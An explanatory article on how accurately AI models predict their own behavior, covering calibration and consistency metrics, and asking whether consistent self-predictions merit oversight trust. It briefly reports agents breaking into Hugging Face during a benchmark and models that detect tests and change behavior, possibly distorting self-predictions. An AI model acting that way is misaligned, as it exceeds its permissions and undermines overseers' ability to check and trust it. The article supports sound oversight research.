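# Consistency of AI Self-Predictions and Whether It Earns Trust

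## Self-predictions and how their accuracy is scored

A self-prediction is a statement by an AI model about what it will do, such as whether it will solve a problem, refuse a request, or abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Researchers compare these predictions with the model's behavior. The results can help people who run AI systems decide how closely to check them, since a model with a good record of predicting its own behavior might need less checking.

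Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran a simple version of the test in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, using 1,140 Python programming problems. They showed a model each problem, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was, from 0% to 100%, to write a correct solution in a single attempt. The prompt added that a later failure would be very costly. Separately, they gave the same model each problem without its earlier estimate, asked for the code and checked whether it worked. Every model overestimated how many problems it would solve, but most tended to give higher estimates to the problems they could solve than to those they could not. A single score would not show both how far a model misjudges its overall success rate and how well its estimates separate easier problems from harder ones.

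### The set-up

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. It writes by drawing one piece after another from those probabilities. Researchers call this sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely piece, so its answers barely vary. The same question can get different answers at temperature one. The prompt is the text that a user or developer supplies, and the context is everything available to the model while it writes, including earlier turns of the conversation. A new conversation starts with an empty context, so nothing carries over from the old one unless someone pastes it in. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. It changes the model itself, so its effects last across conversations.

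Researchers have asked models to predict three things: whether they will succeed at a task, as in the Python experiment; whether they will refuse a request; and, in the remaining studies, how often they will behave in some other way. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked each model whether it would refuse requests ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous and how confident it was, then sent it each request in a fresh context. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured, among many other things, how often a model drops a correct answer under pushback in each subject of an exam, and asked the model to forecast those rates.

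The prediction and the behavior should come from separate conversations. If the prediction is still in the context when the model does the task, the model may act to match it, and the researcher then measures the prediction's influence instead of its accuracy. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tried both setups and regard the separate one as the relevant test for deployment, where a model's description of itself and its later behavior rarely share a context. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict a property of their answer, such as whether a number would be odd or even, because a model asked to predict its whole answer could simply produce it.

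A self-prediction can also be a report on work the model has already done. Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, and on a short problem that reasoning can contain the entire solution. Barkan and colleagues prevented this in their single-step experiment by setting the reasoning allowance to zero, but that leaves out the way people now use these models.

Sampling makes the behavior harder to measure because it turns many facts about a model into rates. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for a certain problem was to call any of a list of built-in functions. It answered 0.92, but only one of five sampled solutions did so, a rate of 0.20. The error is large, but five samples give only a rough estimate, and a model whose true rate was 0.4 would quite often show 0.2. Blandfort and Pawar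 account for this noise by estimating a ceiling for each comparison, which is the score a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measured rates.

### Accuracy against a base rate

For yes-or-no predictions the natural score is the share that come true:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{\text{number of predictions}}$$

Accuracy alone can be very misleading. Zeng and colleagues ask models whether a small edit to a prompt would change their answer. If edits change a model's answer in only 5% of cases, a model that always replies "no" scores 0.95 without showing any ability to identify the cases that change. Similarly, Binder and colleagues note that a model that produces even numbers 80% of the time can reach 80% accuracy by always predicting "even".

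The remedy is to subtract what a lazy guesser would get. Zeng and colleagues call the result skill:

$$\text{skill} = \text{score of the model} - \text{score of a rule that ignores the case at hand}$$

Skill is the model's accuracy minus the rule's accuracy. A model with 0.96 accuracy where the rule gets 0.95 has a skill of 0.01. A model with 0.80 accuracy where the rule gets 0.50 has a skill of 0.30, so it is a much better self-predictor despite its lower accuracy.

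### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A model's stated probabilities can have good calibration but poor discrimination, or the reverse. If a model is well calibrated, it solves about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success, for example. Discrimination is how well the model gives higher probabilities to the tasks it solves than to the tasks it fails.

A model might predict its chance of success on each of ten tasks. It might give 90% to five tasks and solve three of them, then give 50% to the other five and solve two.

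The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual success, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, $\bar{c}_b$ is the mean confidence in the bin and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of successes. In the example, one bin has a mean confidence of 90% and a success rate of 60%, a gap of 0.30. The other has a mean confidence of 50% and a success rate of 40%, a gap of 0.10. Each bin holds half the tasks, so the ECE is 0.20, where 0 is a perfect score.

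The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a simpler reading. Pair every success with every failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{successes} \times \text{failures}}$$

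The example has five successes and five failures, which make 25 pairs of one success and one failure. In nine pairs, the prediction was 90% for the success and 50% for the failure. In twelve, the two predictions were tied, and in four, the failure had the higher prediction. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

The Brier score rolls both properties into one number, the average squared distance between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

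$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the model succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, and lower scores are better. The model averages 0.29 over the ten tasks, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, although it ranks the tasks better than chance.

Changing the stated numbers while leaving the outcomes alone shows how the scores divide the work:

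| Forecasts for the same ten tasks | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five tasks, 50% for five | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 60% for the same five, 40% for the rest | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 50% for every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The bottom row shows that a constant answer can be perfectly calibrated, if the constant equals the success rate, and still not help an overseer decide which tasks to check. The middle row shows that shrinking the numbers afterward can repair calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, encountered this when they had coding agents (models that edit files and run commands over many steps) estimate whether finished patches were correct. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but 35% of the patches worked. Fitting a simple correction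 curve to those estimates reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but a curve that preserves order could not improve their AUROC of 0.58. Fitting the curve also requires known outcomes, so the correction can't be used where nobody has measured any.

Papers differ in how they report these scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) subtracts both ECE and the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better. Its AUROC formula gives no credit for ties, which lowers the score a lot when a model repeats a few round numbers. The ten-task example would score 0.36 under this formula.

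### Correlation between predicted and measured rates

Where the thing to predict is itself a rate, researchers often use the Pearson correlation between the predicted rates $x_i$ and the measured rates $y_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation between predicted and measured rates runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose a model predicts that it will give in to pushback 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in three subjects, and the measured rates are 40%, 50% and 90%. The correlation is about 0.94 because the predictions rise with the measured rates, but they are 40 percentage points too low on average. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the average signed error, which is −0.40 here.

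If a model makes the same prediction every time, the correlation between its predictions and its behavior is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Blandfort and Pawar count the correlation as zero in this case. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted 0% for every subject when asked how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure.

### Early work

The scores are older than language models, but *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) did much to establish their use for models judging themselves. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, studied models far weaker than today's and measured two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its proposed answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer, which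 makes it a self-prediction in the full sense. To get the true value of P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and calculated the fraction that were correct, so 20 correct answers gave a target of 0.67. They then trained the model to output this number through an added component rather than in words.

The largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated on trivia questions like those it had trained on, with an AUROC of 0.86. On LAMBADA, a story-completion test it had not trained on, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The Brier score rose to 0.43, much worse than answering 50% every time, because the model gave low probabilities to almost every question. Training on that kind of question as well raised the AUROC to 0.85 and lowered the Brier score to 0.11. Kadavath and colleagues also noted that a model might learn how hard questions are in general instead of what it knows itself. That concern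 has since led to a debate over whether models have any introspective knowledge at all.

The drop on unfamiliar questions matters more here than the success on familiar ones, because people most want a self-prediction in unfamiliar settings.

### Why overseers want self-predictions

Asking a model to predict its own behavior is useful mainly when running the model and watching it is impractical. Blandfort and Pawar point out that behavioral tests cover a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may meet. The hardest situations to recreate faithfully are long tasks that involve software tools and several parties, and models now do much of their work in such situations. Asking a question takes very little effort by comparison, and Kocielnik and colleagues hope that such quick probes can replace large batteries of tests that require far more resources.

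Another reason is that when failure would have serious consequences, an estimate has to come before the attempt to help decide whether to make it, as Barkan and colleagues argue. Estimates could also direct scarce human attention. Kaddour and colleagues describe sending work with a low estimate to human reviewers and passing work with a high one automatically, and Gondil proposes the same for requests where a model is unsure whether it will refuse. Both recognize that this scheme depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Gondil found that Llama 3.1 405B separated the requests it would refuse from the rest about as well as the Claude models did, but its ECE was 0.216, compared with 0.017 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its most confident predictions were right only 76% of the time.

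Some behavior is also dangerous to measure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, in connection with a cybersecurity benchmark. Even a safe, affordable test may not show how a model behaves in real use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the expert report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, says some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly. Such a model could presumably distort its self-predictions too, so asking it to predict its own behavior doesn't avoid the problem.

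All the scores above compare forecasts with outcomes. Overseers have few or no outcomes in the settings where they have the strongest reasons to ask for self-predictions, so they cannot compute an ECE, an AUROC or a correlation. They can still repeat the question, reword it, or ask it in another conversation, and see whether the answer stays the same. This stability is called the consistency of a self-prediction, and overseers can check it without knowing what the model actually does. Can consistency stand in for accuracy when nobody can check accuracy?

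## What it means for a self-prediction to be consistent

Suppose a model gives itself an 80% chance of fixing a certain bug. If it still answers about 80% when an overseer repeats the question, rewords it or adds that a failure would be expensive, the self-prediction is consistent. Researchers also use the word for other properties, some of which nobody can check without watching the model act:

| Property | What it compares | Requires observing the behavior? |
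|---|---|---|
| Repetition consistency | Predictions given when the identical question comes again | No |
| Rephrasing consistency | Predictions given when the wording or answer format changes but the meaning does not | No |
| Context consistency | Predictions given across conversations, assigned roles, framings and apparent stakes | No |
| Behavioral consistency | What the model does on repeated or reworded tasks | Yes |
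| Accuracy, which some authors call self-consistency | The prediction and the behavior | Yes |

A model can predict, each time it is asked, that it will solve a problem 60% of the time, and then solve it in three of five attempts. Its prediction is consistent and accurate, although its behavior is inconsistent.

### Repeating, rewording and moving the question

Psychologists have long tested questionnaires for consistency, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) applies their terms to language models. Test–retest reliability is how stable the answers are when the same prompt is repeated, and parallel-forms reliability is how stable they are across equivalent versions of the prompt.

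Repetition is the easiest of these tests to pass. A model at temperature zero will almost always pass it, but Lin points out that this setting may be the least representative of ordinary use. The repeats also have to come from separate conversations, because within one conversation the model can see its first answer and tends to stick to it, so agreement may only reflect the transcript. A good record also no longer applies once the developer updates the model.

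Rewording a question can expose instability that repeating it might miss. Lin describes an experiment in which many of the models' preferences in moral dilemmas reversed when researchers relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

Consistency across contexts is harder to interpret because the correct prediction may change with the context. For example, a model might refuse more requests when its instructions tell it to act as a tutor for young children. If it did, but predicted the same refusal rate with and without those instructions, at least one of the predictions would be wrong. An overseer can therefore fault a model for changing its prediction only if they have reason to think its behavior stays the same.

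### When "self-consistency" means accuracy

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, start from the usual definition. If $g(p)$ is the model's response to a prompt $p$, and $\sim$ means "has the same meaning as", a model is self-consistent when

$$p \sim q \;\Rightarrow\; g(p) \sim g(q)$$

for all prompts $p$ and $q$. They then count "what would your response to this prompt be?" as another wording of the prompt itself. Under that reading, a model that correctly predicts its own response has given equivalent answers to equivalent prompts. They call this hypothetical consistency.

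Their experiment used four GPT-3 models, which are now very old. Each model saw the start of a Wikipedia passage or an everyday dialogue and had to pick its own next few words from five options. The other options were the original text and the other three models' continuations. Guessing would score 20%, and the three smaller models scored about that. The largest scored between 26% and 37%. Chen and colleagues needed each model's actual continuation to mark its answers, so they were measuring the accuracy of its self-predictions.

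Later work still uses "consistency" in this sense. Binder and colleagues describe introspection as a form of self-consistency between a model's report and the property it reports. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies "hypothetical (in)consistency" to models that misjudge what they would have decided in a different situation. A self-consistency figure may or may not compare predictions with behavior, so readers have to check whether the researchers tested the behavior itself.

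Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a framework that covers both. They take a set of related inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the model's outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and define a consistency function $\phi$ that is higher when the outputs fit together better. The model's consistency is the expected value of that function over its sampled outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, \dots, x_n, y_1, \dots, y_n)\right]$$

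For a pair of inputs, the basic form is

$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)\right] - 1$$

where $R$ is a relation between the inputs, $S$ is the relation that the outputs should then have, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A consistent pair scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1. For rephrasing consistency, $R$ could be "these questions mean the same" and $S$ could be "these probabilities differ by at most five points". Answers of 80% and 78% to two wordings would score 0, and answers of 80% and 40% would score −1.

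$S$ can require the output to change in a corresponding way when the input changes, rather than stay the same. Pres and colleagues also cover this property, called equivariance. In the tutor example, $S$ could require the predicted refusal rate to rise, but someone would first have to know that the behavior changes in that direction.

The framework also separates instance-level from meta-level relations. Two responses have a meta-level relation when one describes the model's behavior on other inputs, as in "I would refuse this request but not that one", and an instance-level relation when neither describes the other. Two self-predictions about the same bug therefore have an instance-level relation, while a self-prediction and the model's attempt to fix the bug have a meta-level relation.

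Pres and colleagues treat calibration as meta-level consistency. For a question the model will attempt $N$ times, they write

$$\phi_{\text{cal}} = \text{score}\left(q,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\right)$$

where $q$ is the model's stated chance of answering correctly and $a_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The score is highest when the stated chance matches the success rate. They note that the model cannot compute $a_i$ by itself and that the value has to come from an outside source of truth. A refusal needs no answer key, but somebody still has to send the request and see what happens. An overseer without outcomes can therefore compute the instance-level function for a set of self-predictions and cannot compute the meta-level one.

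A model can easily satisfy the instance-level function in useless ways. If it replies "I would never do that" to every question about misconduct, it scores a perfect 0 across all wordings. Pres and colleagues, who argue for training models on such functions, acknowledge that a model could satisfy one by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They propose combining the consistency objective with ordinary training that rewards helpful, specific answers.

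### How a steady prediction can be wrong

Suppose a model predicts the same quantity $k$ times, giving answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ with mean $\bar{x}$, and the true value is $\theta$. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (x_i - \theta)^2}_{\text{mean squared error}} = \underbrace{(\bar{x} - \theta)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The variance is how much the answers differ from each other, so it measures inconsistency, and anyone can compute it from the answers alone. The bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, so computing it requires the true value.

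Suppose two models each succeed at a task 40% of the time, and each predicts its success rate under five wordings of the question:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.35, 0.50, 0.40 |
| Mean prediction | 0.804 | 0.410 |
| Squared bias | 0.1632 | 0.0001 |
| Variance | 0.0001 | 0.0184 |
| Mean squared error | 0.1633 | 0.0185 |

Model A is far more consistent, but its error is almost nine times model B's. Even model B's worst predictions miss by only 20 percentage points, while model A's best misses by 39. An overseer who did not know the true rate might well prefer model A because its predictions vary less.

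The numbers are invented, so they show only that this can happen, but the identity holds for any numbers. Squared bias cannot be negative, so the mean squared error is at least as large as the variance. Model B's error is therefore at least 0.0184 whatever its true success rate is, because answers that disagree cannot all be right. We learn much less from agreement, since Model A's error could be as low as 0.0001 or, if it never succeeds at the task, as high as 0.65.

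Inconsistency is also easier to repair than consistent error. Averaging model B's five predictions gives 0.41, because its errors largely cancel. Averaging model A's gives 0.804, and including more of its predictions would presumably not help.

This assumes that the true success rate is the same for every wording. That is reasonable if the overseer rewords only the request for a prediction ("how likely are you to solve this?" or "what are your chances?") and leaves the task unchanged. If the overseer also rewords the task, the success rate may change, and some of the variation in the predictions could be correct.

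### How inconsistency limits accuracy

Psychologists have a related result for predictions about many different cases. Suppose a model predicts its success rate on each of 50 tasks. Each prediction $X$ is the sum of a stable part $T$, which is what the model would answer on average over repeats and rewordings, and a random error. The reliability of the predictions is the share of their variance that comes from the stable part:

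$$r_X = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

The measured success rates $Y$ also have a stable part $U$ and a reliability $r_Y$, since a handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of a rate. If the errors are independent of each other and of the stable parts, they add to the variance of $X$ and $Y$ but not to their covariance. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations then gives

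$$\rho(X, Y) = \rho(T, U)\,\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y} \;\le\; \sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}$$

Noise in the two measurements makes the observed correlation weaker than the correlation between their stable parts. Since the correlation between the stable parts cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares the internal geometry of small language models, gives the example of two measures with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, which cannot correlate above 0.85 even when the same thing underlies both. In Lin's example, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 cannot correlate above $\sqrt{0.40}$, or about 0.63, with a perfectly measured outcome. If a model's self-predictions have a reliability of 0.50 and the measure of its behavior has a reliability of 0.70, the correlation between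 them cannot exceed 0.59.

This bound is the strongest link between consistency and accuracy. A model whose self-predictions change greatly with the wording cannot predict its own behavior well from one answer to the next. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Even when perfect reliability on both sides raises the ceiling to 1, the actual correlation can be zero or negative, because $\rho(T, U)$ can take any value.

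Lin illustrates the two failures with thermometers. One that reads 98.6°F, 103.2°F and 95.1°F for the same healthy person cannot detect a fever. A clinical thermometer in boiling water shows its maximum reading every time, which is of little use for finding the water's temperature. A model that reports 95% confidence in everything is like the second thermometer.

Reliability in this technical sense is stricter than giving similar answers to similar questions, because it compares random variation with the real differences between cases. Suppose a model predicts about 0.80 for all 50 tasks, and its answers vary by about 0.01 whenever the wording changes. It looks extremely consistent on any single task, but its reliability is close to zero because nearly all the variation in its predictions comes from wording rather than from differences between tasks. To detect this, an overseer has to test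 many cases, each under a few wordings, because testing one question under many wordings doesn't show whether predictions differ between cases.

The bound also depends on the errors being independent, because shared noise can inflate a correlation. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, comparing two models on the same sample of sentences instead of separate samples raised their agreement by 0.035. Something similar could happen if a model predicted its behavior and did the task in the same conversation, where a chance feature of the context might influence both.

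Researchers sometimes divide an observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate what it would be without noise. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does this for automated judges of text and warns that low reliabilities make the result more uncertain. The corrected figure can help show whether a model has some stable knowledge of itself, but it is a poor guide for an overseer who acts on a single self-prediction, because that prediction still contains the noise.

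### How consistently agents behave

Reliability has a different meaning in engineering. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses the term for whether a system performs its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions. Someone must therefore define what counts as a failure and which conditions the claim covers. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet do this precisely for AI agents, which face open-ended tasks in changing environments. They instead propose twelve measures in four groups, most of which concern what agents do rather than what they predict.

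The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made software tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

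| Dimension | What the measures cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources | Outcomes often differed between runs; agents chose similar kinds of action but in varying order |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, format changes and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with failures and new formats; sensitivity to rewording varied widely |
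| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agent's stated confidence | Calibration improved in recent models; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench |

Rabanser and colleagues averaged the first three dimensions into one score, which improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. They left safety out because a good average can hide a rare disaster.

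To measure outcome consistency, they take the share $s$ of runs in which the agent solved a task and give the task a score of

$$(2s - 1)^2$$

The agent's outcome consistency, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average of these scores over all tasks. Five successes out of five give a task a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Zero successes also give 1, so an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because those models reliably failed them.

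With only five runs, the measure also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with exactly a 50% chance of success on each attempt should score 0, but its five results will often lean one way by luck, so its average score will be 0.20. The low scores that Rabanser and colleagues report may therefore understate how erratic the agents are.

Behavioral consistency limits how well anyone can predict a single run. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, the best possible forecast is $p$ itself, and its expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$. Since $(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$, the lowest average Brier score that any forecaster can expect is

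$$\frac{1 - C_{\text{out}}}{4}$$

when $C_{\text{out}}$ uses the true probabilities. At an outcome consistency of 0.60, even a model with perfect knowledge of its own success rates would have an expected Brier score of 0.10. Part of a self-prediction's error can thus come from erratic behavior instead of poor self-knowledge. A model that always fails is the easiest to predict, and it can still confidently predict success.

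The agents in this study gave their confidence after finishing each task, so they were assessing completed work rather than forecasting. On GAIA, recent models became better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not at identifying which tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, all the agents were badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed modest improvement. Discrimination had generally risen there, but for most models, accepting only the most confident answers still worked little better than choosing at random. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which had a modest advantage.

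Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's original 50 airline tasks, so only 26 remained. Calibration looked noticeably better on the corrected set, because a faulty answer key marks some correct answers wrong and makes the agent look overconfident.

Rabanser and colleagues used one software setup per benchmark and set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which might overstate how reliable agents are in ordinary use. They accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. People can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent could do well on all these measures of consistency, robustness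 and calibration while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

### How averages hide changing answers

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and then reworded versions of them. If 60 correct answers become wrong and 60 wrong answers become correct, accuracy is unchanged, but 12% of the results have flipped.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. It used two benchmarks of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. A language model wrote several rewordings of each question, and automatic checks removed those that were too close to the original or changed its meaning. Human annotators examined about 1,250 pairs and confirmed 92–98% of them, depending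 on the benchmark. The researchers turned off random sampling, so it could not explain the differences.

Average accuracy on the reworded questions was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the originals, and never more than 7.3 points away. Faghih and colleagues also calculated a mismatch rate, the share of questions where the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings. On TruthfulQA, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original questions and by majority vote across wordings, but its mismatch rate was 23.1%. Answers to factual questions could count as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some mismatches may be changes between incorrect and not attempted, which don't affect accuracy. Any changes to and from correct answers canceled out. A few faulty rewordings could explain only a small part of this mismatch rate.

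Larger models were less affected by changes in wording, but their results still varied. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA in the original wording and 38.4% by majority vote, with a mismatch rate of 13.9%. Its results varied with the wording on almost 30% of the questions. Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but they repeated identical tasks that took many steps. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve such tasks and so vary more between runs. Short questions with one correct answer leave less room for that variation.

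Taking the majority answer across wordings raised accuracy in only 8 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark. Voting can remove random errors, as averaging did for model B's invented predictions, but not errors that the model makes under most wordings.

These are answers to questions, not self-predictions, but the same cancellation could hide changes in self-predictions. A model's average predicted refusal rate could be 30% under two wordings even if the model predicted refusal for different requests each time. An overseer who wants to know which requests need attention has to compare the predictions request by request.

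Llama-3.1 8B was highly consistent on SimpleQA, with a mismatch rate of 2.6% (far lower than GPT-4.1's), but it answered only 0.9% of the questions correctly. In a further test on part of the benchmark, it declined to answer about 95% of the time.

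## The argument for trusting consistent self-predictions

Overseers can check consistency in places where they cannot check accuracy, so it would help them a great deal if consistent self-predictions were usually accurate. The argument that they are has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseers can measure the consistency of a model's self-predictions even where they cannot measure its behavior.
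2. A model that predicts itself accurately will give consistent predictions.
3. A model that predicts itself inaccurately will usually give inconsistent ones.
4. Consistency is therefore evidence of accuracy, and a consistent model merits some oversight trust, meaning less checking or more reliance on its word.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of checking whether models' self-reports are consistent goes back to *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023). Perez and Long were asking whether AI systems might have pain, desires or conscious experiences, and so matter morally for their own sake. Researchers who study these states in humans mostly rely on what people report, but a language model's "I am in pain" is poor evidence because the model may be imitating human writing or repeating what its developers rewarded. Perez and Long suggest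 training models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, in the hope that the skill carries over to questions about consciousness, whose answers nobody can check. Consistency is one of several tests they propose for whether the training has worked.

They ask for "a basic level of consistency" before a self-report counts for much. If a model answers "no" to "Can you feel pain?" and "yes" to the reworded "Are you able to feel pain?", the contradiction undermines both answers as evidence. The same goes for contradictory answers to one prompt sampled several times. This requirement does not imply that a consistent report is credible, or that a model that gives inconsistent reports lacks the state in question. A parrot that utters both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" can probably feel pain, but we would need other evidence to know.

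Perez and Long argue that a model's self-reports deserve more weight the less they vary between similar versions of the model. Developers could measure this by training several versions that differ only in some minor respect, such as the order of the training examples, and asking each the same questions. Perez and Long also give more credence to reports that survive contrary evidence, since someone who has just stubbed a toe will not be argued out of believing that it hurts.

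Perez and Long want developers to prepare for these tests by filtering or labeling training text that could teach a model what to say about its inner states, and by not rewarding particular answers. Without those steps, the tests are much less informative. If a developer rewards one standard self-description, the model will probably keep giving it when questions are reworded, when it is retrained with a new random seed, and even when it is shown considerable contrary evidence.

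The argument about oversight goes further than Perez and Long did by treating agreement across wordings as positive evidence and drawing a practical conclusion about how much to check. But its premises are easier to test than claims about pain, because it concerns behavior, which people can at least sometimes observe.

### Measuring consistency, and why accurate models would show it

The first premise is true if the overseer is careful. Measuring consistency takes only questions and answers, but the conversations must be kept separate, and a failure to do so can go unnoticed. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* (2026), a forum post by an engineering manager, describes such a case. The manager repeatedly asked commercial chatbots the same questions and at first left on the memory feature, which carries information from one conversation to the next. This made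 the answers artificially consistent until the feature was turned off.

The second premise is also mostly right, since predictions that vary a lot with the wording of the question cannot all be accurate. The exceptions arise when the quantity being predicted also changes. Perez and Long point out that a model's states might differ when it is prompted to simulate a calculator and when it is prompted to write a poem, so contradictory reports from the two contexts could both be true. They add that a prompt can change how honest the answers are. If a model contradicts itself only when told to be disingenuous, that is little reason to discard what it said when told to be truthful.

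Both exceptions apply to self-predictions. For example, the correct prediction for the model told to act as a tutor changes with its role. Rewording the question while keeping the role fixed avoids most of these problems. Accurate models would probably pass a sensible consistency test most of the time.

### What Bayes' rule implies

How much a passed test should change an overseer's mind depends on how often inaccurate models pass it too. Write $A$ for "this model predicts itself accurately" and $C$ for "its predictions are consistent". Bayes' rule gives

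$$P(A \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)}$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models predict their own behavior accurately, and 90% of those 300 are consistent. Then 270 accurate models pass a consistency test. If 30% of the 700 inaccurate models are also consistent, another 210 pass, and the chance that a consistent model is accurate rises from 0.30 to 270/480, or about 0.56. If 85% of the inaccurate models are consistent, 595 of them pass, and the chance is 270/865, or about 0.31, so the overseer learns almost nothing from the test.

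The same calculation applies to the models that fail. In the first case, 30 accurate and 490 inaccurate models fail, so an inconsistent model has a 0.06 chance of being accurate. In the second case, 30 accurate and only 105 inaccurate models fail, so the chance is 30/135, or 0.22.

| Share of inaccurate models that are consistent | Share of all models that are consistent | Chance of accuracy if consistent | Chance of accuracy if inconsistent |
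|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 69% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 85% | 86.5% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

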